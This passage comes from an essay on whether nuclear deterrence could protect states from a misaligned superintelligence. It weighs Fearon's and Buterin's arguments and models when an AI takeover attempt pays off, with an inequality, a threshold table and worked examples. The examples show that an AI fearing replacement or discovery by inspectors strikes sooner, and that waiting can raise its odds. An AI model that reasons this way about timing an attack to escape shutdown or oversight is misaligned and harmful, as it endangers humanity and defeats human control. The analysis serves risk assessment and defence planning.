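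Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure than either side. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. They also warn that even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon's case seems strong for large arsenals and for AI only somewhat better than today's. It is much weaker for France's few submarines against an attacker that had gained decades of technical progress and most of the world's factories.

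### What nuclear weapons leave undefended

Most countries could not use this defence, because only nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons. Dozens of the others rely on an American promise to retaliate for them, but in the race ending, the attacker controls the American government's decisions. Giving nuclear weapons to hundreds of local authorities would be far more dangerous than leaving them unarmed.

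Nuclear retaliation also has to threaten something the attacker values. Members of a junta would presumably want to keep their cities and stay alive. A misaligned AI might care only about its data centres, power stations and factories. Once Consensus-1 has covered prairies and icecaps with them, a hundred warheads could destroy only a small fraction of them, and many of the people killed would be ones the defenders wanted to save. Fearon's argument is about countries that use AI, and he says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself.

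Deterrence works poorly against attacks that nobody can trace. If a slow-acting pathogen appeared in a dozen cities, French leaders might not know whom to retaliate against, or might blame the wrong country. Deterrence also works poorly against gradual expansion. Consensus-1 spends three months building around human settlements before it kills anyone, and a president would struggle to decide when that expansion justified a nuclear war.

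### Whether likely failure would deter an attacker

Even defenders who would probably lose a war might deter one, if Buterin is right in *My response to AI 2027* that a likely partial failure would put the attacker off. A simple calculation shows when that holds. Let V be the value to the attacker of winning, F the value of trying and failing, and W the value of waiting. If p is its chance of winning, striking is worth pV + (1 − p)F. It therefore strikes if

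p > (W − F)/(V − F)

If an AI values complete control (V) at 1 and being shut down (F) at 0, it would strike only if its chance of winning exceeded the value it places on not striking (W). An AI that already gets most of what it wants might put W at 0.8, and so would need a chance above 80 per cent. One that expected its developers to replace it soon might put W at 0.2, and would strike at anything above 20 per cent. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is satisfied with its situation and has no rivals, and weakest for one that fears discovery. Rendall and colleagues describe how people could be tempted to shut the AI down before it acts, while the AI is tempted to act before they do.

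The value of failure matters just as much, as the table shows.

| Result of a failed strike | F | Bar if W = 0.8 | Bar if W = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation destroys other things the attacker values | −0.5 | 87% | 47% |
| The attacker is shut down | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| The attacker still has a 70% chance of winning the war that follows | 0.7 | 33% | Strikes at any odds |

The bottom row is Kokotajlo's case. If filters and secure networks stop a sudden knockout, but the attacker's robots will probably win the longer war, the attacker loses fairly little when the first strike fails. Weak success therefore deters much less without some prospect of strong success.

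W can also change with time, and an attacker that waits can still strike later. Suppose Consensus-1 has a 60 per cent chance of winning this year and would have a 90 per cent chance next year, with a 5 per cent risk that somebody discovers its plans and shuts it down in the meantime. Waiting gives it an 85.5 per cent chance of winning (0.95 × 0.9), so it waits. If its chance would rise to only 92 per cent the year after, waiting again would lower its overall chance from 90 to 87.4 per cent (0.95 × 0.92), so it strikes in the second year. The defences have only delayed the attack by a year.

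A year's delay could still help the defenders if they used it well. If their production grew as fast as the attacker's, the attacker's odds might never improve enough to make an attack worthwhile. The defenders could also look for signs of misalignment, but better inspections could prompt the AI to attack sooner. If the AI had a 60 per cent chance of winning now and a 90 per cent chance next year, raising the chance of discovery from 5 to 40 per cent would cut its odds from waiting to 54 per cent (0.6 × 0.9), so it would strike immediately. The inspections would have been much safer earlier, when the AI's odds were lower. With a 10 per cent chance of winning this year and 30 per cent next year, it would still prefer to wait, since waiting would give it an 18 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.3), and the inspectors would have a 40 per cent chance of catching it first.

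Defenders who are falling behind have the opposite incentive, which is to fight early. If France expected to be outnumbered 4 to 1 in four years, its best chance of winning would be now. Rendall and colleagues note that states have historically started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that governments would do so over AI at present, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because the countries they would have to attack, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The same two obstacles would also protect a misaligned AI while its factories were still few enough to destroy.
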